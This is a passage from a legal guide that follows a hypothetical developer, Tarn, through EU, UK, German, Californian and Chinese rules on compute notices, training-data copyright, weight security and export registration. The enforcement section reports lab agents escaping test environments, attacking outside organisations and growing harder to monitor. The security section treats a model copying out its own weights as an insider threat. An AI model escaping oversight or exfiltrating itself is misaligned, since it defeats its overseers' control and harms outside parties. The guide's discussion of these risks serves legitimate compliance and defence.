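At a steady pace, pre-training uses 8.4×10^23 operations a day, so the model passes the European threshold of 10^25 operations after 11.9 days, on 12 March. Tarn's notice is due almost a month earlier, because the company knows from the approved plan that the model will pass the threshold.

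| Date in 2027 | Event | What Tarn has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Board approves the compute plan | Start counting the two weeks for the European notice |
| 15 February | Two weeks have passed | Have notified the AI Office, with an estimate of 1.0×10^26 operations |
| 1 March | Pre-training begins | Begin managing risks over the model's lifecycle; act as a frontier developer in California, since Tarn intends to pass 10^26 |
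| 12 March | Model passes 10^25 operations | Send no second notice, but comply with the European duties for systemic risk |
| 8 June | Pre-training ends | Compare the actual compute with the estimate |
| July and August | Tarn's engineers use the model | Send California a summary of internal-use assessments on schedule, if Tarn's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Before release | Tarn prepares the launch | Appoint a representative in the Union, or check that the existing mandate covers this model; complete the European documents |
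| September | Release | Publish the training summary for the Union and the transparency report for California; meet New York's duties |

If Tarn instead waited until its computers had performed 10^25 operations and then took two weeks to write, it would notify on 26 March, 39 days late. Tarn could easily make this mistake if its compliance staff relied on a usage meter in the data centre and never saw the budget.

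Suppose instead that Tarn's approved plan was for 8×10^24 operations, and on 20 April the engineers got permission to extend the run to 1.5×10^25. The notice would then be due by 4 May. If the total stayed below the threshold, Tarn would owe no notice but would have to keep monitoring.

Tarn may already meet the definition of a frontier developer in California and New York, depending on whether its first model's synthetic data count. It will definitely meet the definition from 1 March because of its second model. Tarn should therefore settle whether it has to register in New York before it starts training that model, rather than wait until September.

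### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. A foreign developer therefore deals with the AI Office about its model rather than with 27 national governments.

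The Commission can demand information, test a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover of €500 million or less, including a small laboratory with almost no revenue.

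The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he may have seen the requests themselves.

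One group of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the other concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. But in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, Virkkunen said about ten companies received requests on safety and about 20 on copyright. Her figures add up to about 30, so Mondaq may have applied the total to the copyright group alone.

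Virkkunen also confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients, so the Commission is already asking companies established outside the Union about models they offer in it. The second group shows how a provider can attract attention by missing a filing. Anyone can see when a company's website lacks a training summary, so the Commission can notice the omission without an inspection abroad.

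The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about certain AI systems, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, the Commission can require documents and further information under Article 91, and it can test the model if the answers are insufficient. A model provider would be unwise to treat a reply as voluntary.

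The most serious cases so far concern the summer's break-ins. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had left their test environments and attacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the central legal question is whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

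The Commission may open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. No fine had followed by early December.

In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the Union market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is difficult to reconcile with the Act's definitions, because a developer places a model on the market by supplying it, and OpenAI did not supply its model to Hugging Face.

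The official's view would also produce strange deadlines. A laboratory could owe nothing on Monday, lose control of an unreleased model that night, and on Tuesday owe a notice about its compute, an incident report and a risk assessment covering training that had finished months before. It could not have met the deadline for the notice and would have had no legal reason to prepare for the other two.

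Bloomberg's sources describe a more promising argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is strongest if the escaped models shared a pre-training run with models already on sale, because the Commission could then bring them under the Act without relying on the escape. The Commission would need to know which run each model came from, so the outcome may depend on a laboratory's own training records.

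These duties rely heavily on what providers report about themselves. An open letter from the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, summarised by Uuk, urges the Union to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including those about compute. At present the Commission can't easily find out that a laboratory on another continent has begun a training run above 10^25 operations and failed to notify it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened other ways to hear of such a run: a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. An engineer who worked on the run can tell the Commission when it began, and a customer may have a contract that mentioned the model months earlier.

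## Checking the training data against the law where the model is used

Tarn copied millions of books, articles and pictures onto its servers to train its model. Suppose the copyright law of its home country allows this. A novelist in Vienna or a photographer in London may still object once people there can use the model, even though nobody copied anything in either city. Whether they have a case depends on which act they complain about. Copying works for training, storing the weights and giving answers to users are separate acts in copyright law, and each can happen in a different country. The EU AI Act also imposes duties that apply even if the novelist has no copyright case.

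### The European duties for models trained abroad

The European documents that Tarn must have ready by release include two about its training data, the copyright policy and the public training summary. The copyright policy must cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns and other information. A 2019 directive requires EU countries to permit copying for this purpose if the works are lawfully accessible, but rightsholders can opt out by reserving their rights. The provider must have a policy for identifying these opt-outs and complying with them.

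According to the European Commission's *Recital 106*, this duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. Freshfields' *The AI Act calling for global compliance with EU copyright* quotes the passage that gives the reason, which is to ensure a "level playing field". Suppose two developers sell to the same customers in Munich. One trains in France and leaves out every newspaper that has opted out. The other trains in a country that doesn't recognise opt-outs and includes those newspapers. Without the recital, the second developer would have more data at no extra cost, and the first would have a good reason to move its next training run abroad.

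Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the recital's passage on foreign training mentions only the copyright policy, not the training summary. This should make little practical difference, because the Act sets no geographical limit on the summary, and a provider can describe its data regardless of which country's copyright law applied when it copied them.

### The objection that copyright is territorial

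The copyright policy is harder to justify for training abroad, because copyright law applies country by country. If a developer copies a German newspaper onto a server in Texas, US law governs the copy, and the newspaper's opt-out under German law has no effect on it. One can therefore argue that a policy of complying with EU copyright law requires nothing of this developer, since EU copyright law doesn't cover anything it did.

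Quintais's *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025) examines whether the Act improperly extends its reach beyond Europe in this way. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports his view that the recital creates more confusion than clarity. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) also objects that Article 53, which contains the binding duty, does not mention training abroad.

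A defender of the recital can reply that the Union is only setting a condition for selling in its market. On this view, the copying in Texas remains lawful and the newspaper can't claim damages for it, but the developer can't sell the resulting model in Munich unless it respected the opt-out. Governments also set conditions on how foreign companies make other imported goods, so the idea isn't unusual.

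This reply is stronger against the complaint that the Union has exceeded its powers than against the objection based on the text. If lawmakers wanted such an unusual copyright rule, they could have put it in the article. But Article 53 contains no exception for foreign training and binds providers wherever they are established, so the recital explains the article without contradicting it. The Court of Justice could decide either way. In the meantime, a developer that plans to sell in the Union should follow the recital, since it would otherwise risk a fine.

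### Models that already exist

A developer can respect opt-outs in its next training run, but it can't easily do so in one that has already finished. The European Commission therefore asks for less from providers of models that were on the Union market before 2 August 2025, which have until August 2027 to comply. A provider need not retrain such a model, or make it "unlearn" particular data, if it can't do so for things it did in the past, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. It must disclose and justify each of these cases.

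The Commission apparently thinks that the copyright duty can affect data that a provider has already used. If the copyright policy concerned only future training, no provider would ever have to retrain an old model, and the concession would have been unnecessary.

The concession depends on when the model entered the Union market, not when it was trained. A model trained in 2023 and sold in Japan ever since gets no extra time if it first enters the Union market in 2026. Tarn's model is in the same position. For models that enter later, the Commission invites providers with difficulties to contact the AI Office for help, but it does not say whether these providers must retrain a model whose developer ignored opt-outs.

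Tarn could respect the opt-outs in all later training, explain in its policy what it did before, and ask the AI Office whether that is enough. It should ask before it signs any European customers, while it can still decide to stay out of the Union. If the answer is no, Tarn might have to repeat the pre-training run, which would take another 8.4×10^25 operations.

### Why the English court never ruled on training

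Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the High Court in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures to train the model, but argued that it had copied none of them in the United Kingdom, and UK copyright covers only acts that take place there.

Most of the training had clearly happened in the United States, but some of Stability's staff and contractors worked in the UK, so Getty hoped to show that some copying took place there too. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, it failed to do so. The training was complicated, Stability had kept few records, and Getty did not properly follow up leads in the documents that Stability disclosed. Stability's witnesses testified that all the work had run on cloud servers outside the UK and that nobody had needed to download the training data to a British computer.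 Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that this also ended a claim based on Getty's database rights.

The case therefore supports training abroad less than it may seem to. The judge had wording added to a later order stating that the court had not ruled on the withdrawn claims, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty dropped those claims for lack of evidence about where the computers were. If an engineer in London had downloaded part of the dataset to a laptop, Getty could have complained of some copying in the UK. A developer with staff in several countries should know where every copy of its training data has been, not only where its main data centre is.

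Getty also withdrew its claim about the pictures the model produced, after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question. So the case left open whether a model's answers to British users can infringe copyright.

### Whether the weights are an infringing copy

Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the finished model. UK law prohibits importing or dealing in infringing copies of a work, even if someone else made them abroad. Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion's weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On that argument, bringing the weights into the country would amount to importing an infringing copy.

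According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Getty had to prove that someone had imported the model into the UK or dealt in it there, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe it was an infringing copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. She found that the weights are the product of patterns learned during training, and that they are not an infringing copy and do not store one.

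In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Getty argues that an infringing copy does not have to contain an actual copy of the work. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as ongoing on 23 November.

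If Getty wins, a British court would have to ask whether the developer would have infringed copyright by training the model in the UK. It would be no defence that the training was lawful where it took place. Foreign training would then matter in the UK through the rules on imports, even though UK law does not apply to the training itself.

A developer could still avoid the problem fairly easily by keeping the weights on servers abroad. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the UK only with the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, because the web version runs on servers abroad. Even if Getty won, Tarn could probably answer questions from London on its home servers, but sending a copy of the weights to a London bank would be risky.

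### Memorised lyrics in Munich

One week after the English judgment, the Munich Regional Court I reached nearly the opposite conclusion about weights. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and the court found that versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT contained the lyrics in reproducible form.

According to the headnotes to LG München I's published judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish that a model has memorised a work by giving it a simple prompt and comparing the answer with the original. Memorised text, such as the lyrics in this case, is a copy under German law because the weights fix it physically and a user can make it perceptible indirectly by prompting the model. It is a copy even though nobody could read it by opening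 the files.

The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI could not rely on the exception for text and data mining. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court applied the exception to copies made while assembling the training data, but not to training the model itself. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

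The two judgments partly concern different facts. A model trained on millions of photographs may retain almost nothing of any particular one, while a language model trained on thousands of copies of a popular song may be able to repeat it. But the courts also approached the weights differently, with the English judge emphasising what the files consist of and the Munich court emphasising what someone can get out of them. The Munich approach is more useful to a rightsholder when the training took place abroad, because storing the weights in Germany is an act in Germany, so GEMA doesn't need to find out where OpenAI trained the model.

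### Training in America, judgment in Munich

On 31 July 2026 the same court went much further in another case brought by GEMA, against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. Suno trained the model in the United States on millions of complete recordings, including the songs in the case, which it had extracted from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier to downloading. Its website also runs in the United States, but it uses an outside company's edge servers, which are near users so that results arrive quickly. For German users, these servers stored the model in Germany.

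GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno the original lyrics of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", with the title and a musical style but no melody or harmony. They entered the same prompt between four and 176 times for each song, and some of the results resembled the original music. Suno blamed the prompts for this. The court answered that the prompts were simple and open-ended, and that the model and what it had memorised determined the music.

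LG München I (2026) made four orders, all limited to the songs in the case. Suno may not:

1. copy the songs in the United States to train a music model;
2. store them in Germany as parameters of such a model;
3. communicate them to the public in Germany by offering the model, or an application that uses it;
4. reproduce adaptations of them in the model's output.

Each breach can cost Suno up to €250,000. The judgment is not final, but GEMA can already enforce any of the four orders if it deposits €150,000 as security. Suno was considering an appeal, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*.

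In the first order, a German court told an American company what it may copy in America. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) describes it as the first European ruling to hold that training entirely outside the Union can lead to copyright liability in Germany. The court reached this result in two steps, without applying German copyright law to the training.

The court relied on a German statute that gives collecting societies a special choice of court to hear the claim. It read the statute as extending to related infringements abroad, but only for collecting societies, so a publisher or record label could not use it to sue Suno in Munich over training in America.

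The court then applied US law to the copying done in the US, as SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) reports. US law permits some copying as "fair use", and American courts had accepted this as a defence for AI training in *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*. The Munich judges distinguished those cases because the claimants in them had not shown that the models closely reproduced the works or harmed the market for them. Suno's model did reproduce the songs, and the judges considered its service a substitute for them.

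The Munich court applied the law of the country where the training took place, which should help a developer whose home country permits the copying. If GEMA sued Tarn in Munich, the court would apply the law of Tarn's home country to the training there, and the claim about training ought to fail because that law permits the copying. Bristows concludes that moving training offshore will not protect a provider against a German collecting society. That is true if the country of training also forbids the copying, as the Munich court understood US law to do.

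It would not protect Tarn against the other three claims, which concern acts in Germany. Tarn could avoid the claim about storage by keeping the weights out of Germany. But the third order does not depend on where the servers are, so Tarn could still be liable if it offered German users a model that reproduces protected songs. Tarn should therefore find out how much the model has memorised before offering it to German customers.

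The Munich judgments may already be influencing where people sue. Axel Scheffler, the UK-based illustrator of *The Gruffalo*, has threatened to sue AI companies over generated images of the character, and The Legal 500 reports that he has proposed doing so in Germany. As an individual, he couldn't use the collecting societies' privilege, so he would do better to base his case on the stored weights and the generated images than on training abroad.

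### The case before the Court of Justice

Unlike the English and German courts, the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU. In its first case on generative AI, a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot. An Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, published his non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026.

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing indicates that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discusses them anyway, including whether EU law can protect works against training outside the Union, but cautions that some of his views on them are provisional. If the Court takes his advice, its judgment will leave the question of foreign training open.

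He does think that training involves copying protected works. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains that, in his view, the exception for text and data mining generally permits this if the developer had lawful access and the rightsholder had not opted out. This view is more generous to developers than the Munich court's position, and would weaken that position if the Court of Justice adopted it. Suno would gain less from it than OpenAI, because circumventing YouTube's barrier is hard to describe as lawful access and GEMA had reserved its rights on its website.

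GEMA published its opt-out in the legal notice on its own site, but Suno took the recordings from YouTube. Software that checked only the pages it was copying from would have missed the opt-out. A provider that wants to comply with the AI Act may therefore need to check for opt-outs by work or by owner as well as by website.

Szpunar's main advice concerns how the model uses news articles while serving users. Gemini can retrieve an article from the web and base its answer on it, which requires no training. He thinks the Union's special right for press publishers can apply to this use without breaching the principle of territoriality. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* summarises his test. A chatbot may infringe the right if it gets around a paywall, or if its answer reuses so much of the article's wording that the user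 no longer needs to read the original. Reporting the facts in the article is allowed. The provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

If Tarn's service searches the web, Tarn could therefore infringe the rights of a Hungarian newspaper that appears nowhere in its training data.

### Tarn's position in Germany and the United Kingdom

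The table assumes that Tarn's home country allows copying for training and that the judgments in *Suno* and *Getty* stand.

| What Tarn does | EU AI Act | German copyright, as the Munich court applies it | UK copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies works at home for training | Owes a copyright policy and a training summary once the model is on the Union market | The law of Tarn's home country applies, so the claim should fail | Not covered |
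| Answers users from its home servers | Same duties | Liable if it offers a model that reproduces protected works | Undecided for answers |
| Puts the weights on a server in the country | Same duties | Also liable for storage if the model has memorised protected works | Not an infringing copy, unless Getty wins its appeal |

Tarn can test for memorisation much as the Munich court did, by entering titles and opening lines and comparing the answers with the originals. If it finds memorised works, it can filter them out of the answers. GEMA argued against Suno that filters address only the output and leave the memorised work in the model. That argument fits the court's reasoning, and under it Tarn would also have to keep the weights off German servers or train the model further until it could no longer reproduce the works. Tarn should also ask its cloud provider where it keeps copies of the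 model, because a service that automatically stores models close to users could put one in Germany without Tarn choosing to.

Complying with the AI Act will not protect Tarn in such a lawsuit. The Munich court held that a provider can meet its duties on the copyright policy and the training summary and still infringe copyright, and it regarded these duties as a way to help rightsholders enforce their rights. The summary could help them prove copying. Getty struggled to prove where Stability had copied its pictures, and Like Company could not show that Google had trained on its articles, but a rightsholder who suspects Tarn can start with the sources Tarn has listed. Tarn's lawyers should therefore compare the summary with the memorisation test results before Tarn publishes it.

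## Keeping the weights secure wherever they are held

If a cloud service stores Tarn's model in Germany without asking Tarn, Tarn has a security problem as well as a copyright problem, because somebody could steal that copy. As long as Tarn serves all its users from its home country, it has one site to guard. Each foreign data centre adds a building, a group of administrators and a country whose authorities may demand access.

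A single site also holds many copies of the weights. Tarn's 500 billion weights take up about a terabyte at two bytes each, and every group of chips that answers requests needs all of them in its memory. A data centre with 50 such groups has 50 working copies, plus the stored copy they load from and any backups.

### Why copies go abroad

Companies often put copies of the weights abroad to reduce delay, though the benefit can be small. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If Tarn's servers are 9,000 kilometres from Munich, a round trip takes at least 90 milliseconds, which someone reading a long answer won't notice. An agent in Munich that sends 300 short requests one after another loses at least 27 seconds. Tarn could avoid most of that delay by running the agent's software next to the model at home and sending only the result to Munich.

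Rules on data location are harder to avoid. A law or a contract may require a hospital to keep its patient records in one country. The rule doesn't cover the weights, but the model has to read the records, so in practice the weights have to be held in that country too.

Some customers, like the Frankfurt bank, want to run the model on their own machines. Tarn then has a copy of the weights in a building where it may have no staff or login access.

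### The European duty

Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article sets no geographical limit. The European Commission's *Recital 115* adds that the protection should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing the servers, algorithms and data sets as well as the weights. The Commission's *Recital 114* applies the same duty whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a product.

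The duty lasts for the model's whole lifecycle, which in the European Commission's view begins with the large pre-training run. It makes sense to protect the weights from the start of that run, even though they are nearly worthless in the first days, because training software regularly saves the unfinished weights and an intruder who gets in during the first week can wait for better ones. A laboratory that secures its systems only after training can't be sure that nobody has already taken a copy.

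Tarn must provide this protection because it sells the model in the Union. If it rented servers in Ireland only to serve customers in Africa, it probably would not have placed the model on the Union market, so Article 55 would not cover the Irish copy, though other European cybersecurity laws might.

### California and the word "unreleased"

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In it, the developer must describe how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

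The statute sets no minimum level of security, but a developer must follow its published framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). This gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer can also redact the published text where necessary to protect its cybersecurity, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

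The legislature did not define "unreleased", which matters for a model that customers can use but not download. One could argue that such a model has been released, because the developer must give its "release date" in the transparency report even if it offers only an API. On that reading, Tarn would no longer have to describe how it protects the weights once it opened the service.

The better reading is that weights stay unreleased until the developer publishes them. The statute defines "model weight" separately, so "unreleased" most naturally describes the weights, which an API customer never receives. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers a developer's "storage" of a model. The narrower reading would end the duty just as copies start to multiply. Tarn should assume that the duty also covers the bank's copy, because the bank is an outside party that could pass the weights on without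 permission.

### What the Code of Practice requires

European regulators have a more detailed text. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a signatory must do to protect a model with systemic risk. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with Article 55.

A signatory first decides which attackers its security must withstand. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state. The Code describes them as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and substantial equipment for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the company. The signatory must also plan for insider threats. These include employees, spies who get hired, accidental leaks and the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights out.

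The Code doesn't name foreign intelligence services, but a signatory must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. For a model of Tarn's size, €1 million is a low figure for an attacker's budget. New York's original law paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, and a government or a rival might spend several million to steal such a model rather than train one. A frontier developer would find it hard to justify planning only for the minimum.

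The main controls on the weights are these:

- The developer keeps a secure register of every device and location that stores them.
- It controls access to those devices, and an alert goes off if someone copies weights to a machine outside its management.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to hold them safely.
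- It decrypts the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.
- It admits only necessary staff to the data centre and regularly inspects the site for unauthorised people and devices.
- It checks at least every six months which people and programs may reach the weights.

The Code also suggests limiting how fast data can leave the systems that have access to the weights. Suppose a site with 50 servers writes 50 billion tokens a day, or 200 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token. If Tarn capped the whole site at that volume, a thief who used the full allowance could remove the terabyte of weights in five days. If Tarn instead capped each server at 4 gigabytes a day, a thief who controlled one server would need 250 days. Limits therefore work much better when set for each server, and better still with an alarm that goes off when the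 answers stop looking like text.

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its report to the AI Office. It may also tighten security in stages as the model becomes more capable.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

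### When protection may end

Under the Code, a signatory must keep protecting a model until its weights are publicly available for download or the signatory has securely deleted them. The commitment therefore continues if the signatory opens an API, licenses a copy to one bank, or retires the model from service while a copy is still stored somewhere.

Samwald and colleagues do not specify who has to make the weights public for the commitment to end. Read literally, Tarn's commitment would end even if a thief posted its weights online, and guarding the remaining copies would then achieve little. Tarn would still have to protect any further-trained version that the thief did not have.

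A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. It also means the commitment could stop applying to Tarn as soon as a competitor releases a better model for download.

But the Code does not explain how to compare two models with different strengths. Tarn's model might be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at finding flaws in software. Signatories are to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so Tarn shouldn't claim the exemption in that case. Article 55 has no such exemption, although less protection may be "adequate" for a model that offers a thief nothing new.

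### When another company's cloud serves the model

Tarn can rent servers and run its own software on them, or let a cloud company offer the model as a managed service. In a managed service, the cloud company receives a copy of the model and operates the software that loads it. It may promise its customers that Tarn can't see their requests. The same separation can prevent Tarn from seeing who has accessed the weights.

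The table describes common designs. A particular contract may differ.

| Where the model runs | Who controls the keys | Who could copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn's servers at home | Tarn | Tarn's administrators |
| Ordinary rented servers | Tarn or the cloud company | Tarn's administrators, and cloud staff who can read the servers' memory |
| Rented servers with confidential computing | Tarn, which releases them only to approved software | Tarn's staff who can change that software; cloud staff only if they defeat the chip's protection |
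| Managed service | Normally the cloud company | The cloud company's administrators |
| Customer's own machines | Normally the customer | The customer's administrators |

Encrypting a stored copy protects it against someone who steals the disk, but not against someone who holds the key. If Tarn keeps the keys at home, it can prevent servers abroad from reloading the model after a restart by refusing to release the keys. But servers that are already running still have the decrypted weights in memory.

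Confidential computing is meant to protect this copy in memory. The chip sets aside a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read, even with full control of the operating system. When the server starts, the chip measures the software in that area and signs the result. Tarn's key server at home checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the software Tarn has approved, and sends the key only if they match. The weights are then readable only inside the protected area. The bank in Frankfurt could run Tarn's model this way on its own machines without being able to copy it.

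These checks give Tarn good evidence of which software received the key, but an approved program with a bug can still leak the weights. Tarn also has to trust the company that made the chip, and an attacker with physical access to the machine and specialised equipment may be able to defeat the protection. The signed measurement normally doesn't show which country the machine is in. The arrangement also doesn't stop customers from training a smaller model on the answers. The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", so a signatory with good reasons may serve a model without it.

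A contract can cover some of the risks that the technology doesn't remove. It can name the permitted data centres, limit which staff may enter them, require prompt warning of a break-in, allow Tarn to send inspectors and oblige the cloud company to delete every copy when the contract ends. If the cloud company breaks these promises, Tarn can claim damages, but it can't get a leaked model back. A local court or government may also be able to override the contract.

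Tarn remains the model's provider in all these arrangements, so it must still provide the protection Article 55 requires. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, but they committed to protecting only their own models, so Tarn should put the Code's measures into the contract.

### Tarn rents servers in Ireland

Suppose Tarn has signed the chapter on safety and security, counts as a large frontier developer in California, and already serves users in Munich and San Francisco from servers in its home country. It now rents 50 servers in Ireland from a cloud company and copies the served version of its model to them.

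It already owed most of its duties before the move. Sales in Munich had made it a provider in the Union, with the notice, the representative, the documentation and the copyright policy that this involves. It already had to secure the model and its home servers, report a theft of the weights to the AI Office and follow its published framework in California. The move changes the following:

- **Register and keys.** Tarn adds the Irish servers and their backups to its register, and decides whether the keys stay at home.
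- **Building.** The cloud company's guards now control the door. If Tarn can't inspect the site as the Code requires, it needs another measure that works as well, such as confidential computing together with independent inspections.
- **Staff.** The Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who might reasonably obtain access to the weights. Some of the cloud company's administrators probably fall into this group.
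- **Report to the AI Office.** If the move seriously weakens Tarn's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, Tarn must update its report, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.
- **California framework.** If Tarn has promised to keep its weights in its own buildings, the move would break that promise. It should change the framework first, and must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of changing it.
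- **Permission.** Tarn may need a licence from its own country, or from the country that supplied its chips, before the weights leave.

Tarn should send to Ireland only the version of the model it serves there. It probably has others, including one without safeguards that its testers use, and no customer needs that one. This protection is limited, because anyone who steals the served version can try to train the safeguards away.

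When the lease ends, Tarn has to delete the Irish copies, including any forgotten backups. If it encrypted all the stored copies with keys used only in Ireland, it can make them all unreadable at once by destroying those keys. That works only if nobody saved a decrypted copy or kept a spare key while the servers were running.

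## Taking a Chinese model abroad: service or transfer of technology

Before Tarn copies its weights to Ireland, it has to find out whether its own country allows their export. A Chinese company in the same position has to consult Announcement No. 48, which China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued on 16 October 2026. The announcement includes a draft list of technologies that companies could export only with a licence, or not at all. It also requires companies to register exports of those technologies, and this requirement took effect the same day. A company that confuses the two may think it needs a licence when it only has to register, or may wait for the final list when it should already have registered.

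### The draft list and the registration duty

China keeps a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the ministries have revised several times since 2001. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), companies may not export a prohibited technology, need a licence to export a restricted one, and only have to file the contract for any other technology.

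The draft would add 40 technologies to the Catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the export of the other 17. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still treats the list as a proposal, but the firm may have written it some weeks earlier. An exporter should check with the Ministry of Commerce whether the list has become law.

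The registration duty lasts until the revised Catalogue takes effect. A company must register on the ministry's online platform before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad, for example by licensing a model's weights.
3. It lets the ownership or actual control of technology in China pass to a foreign entity.
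4. It does something else that the ministry has expressly said it must register.

The exporter must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, according to the ministry's published answers, which the technology site IT Home (2026) reprinted. The duty to register also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. If a company licensed a model to a foreign customer in September and still owes that customer an improved version, the company should therefore register before delivering it.

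Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) reports that the company must give the recipient, destination, purpose and estimated value on the form. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the Catalogue that came with such a duty, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license. The ministry similarly says it wants to learn the demand for these exports and guard against the risks.

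For now, a company can apparently export a technology in the group proposed for prohibition if it registers first. It must also check the existing Catalogue. China added algorithms to the Catalogue in 2020, when the US government was threatening to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

### Which models the draft would restrict

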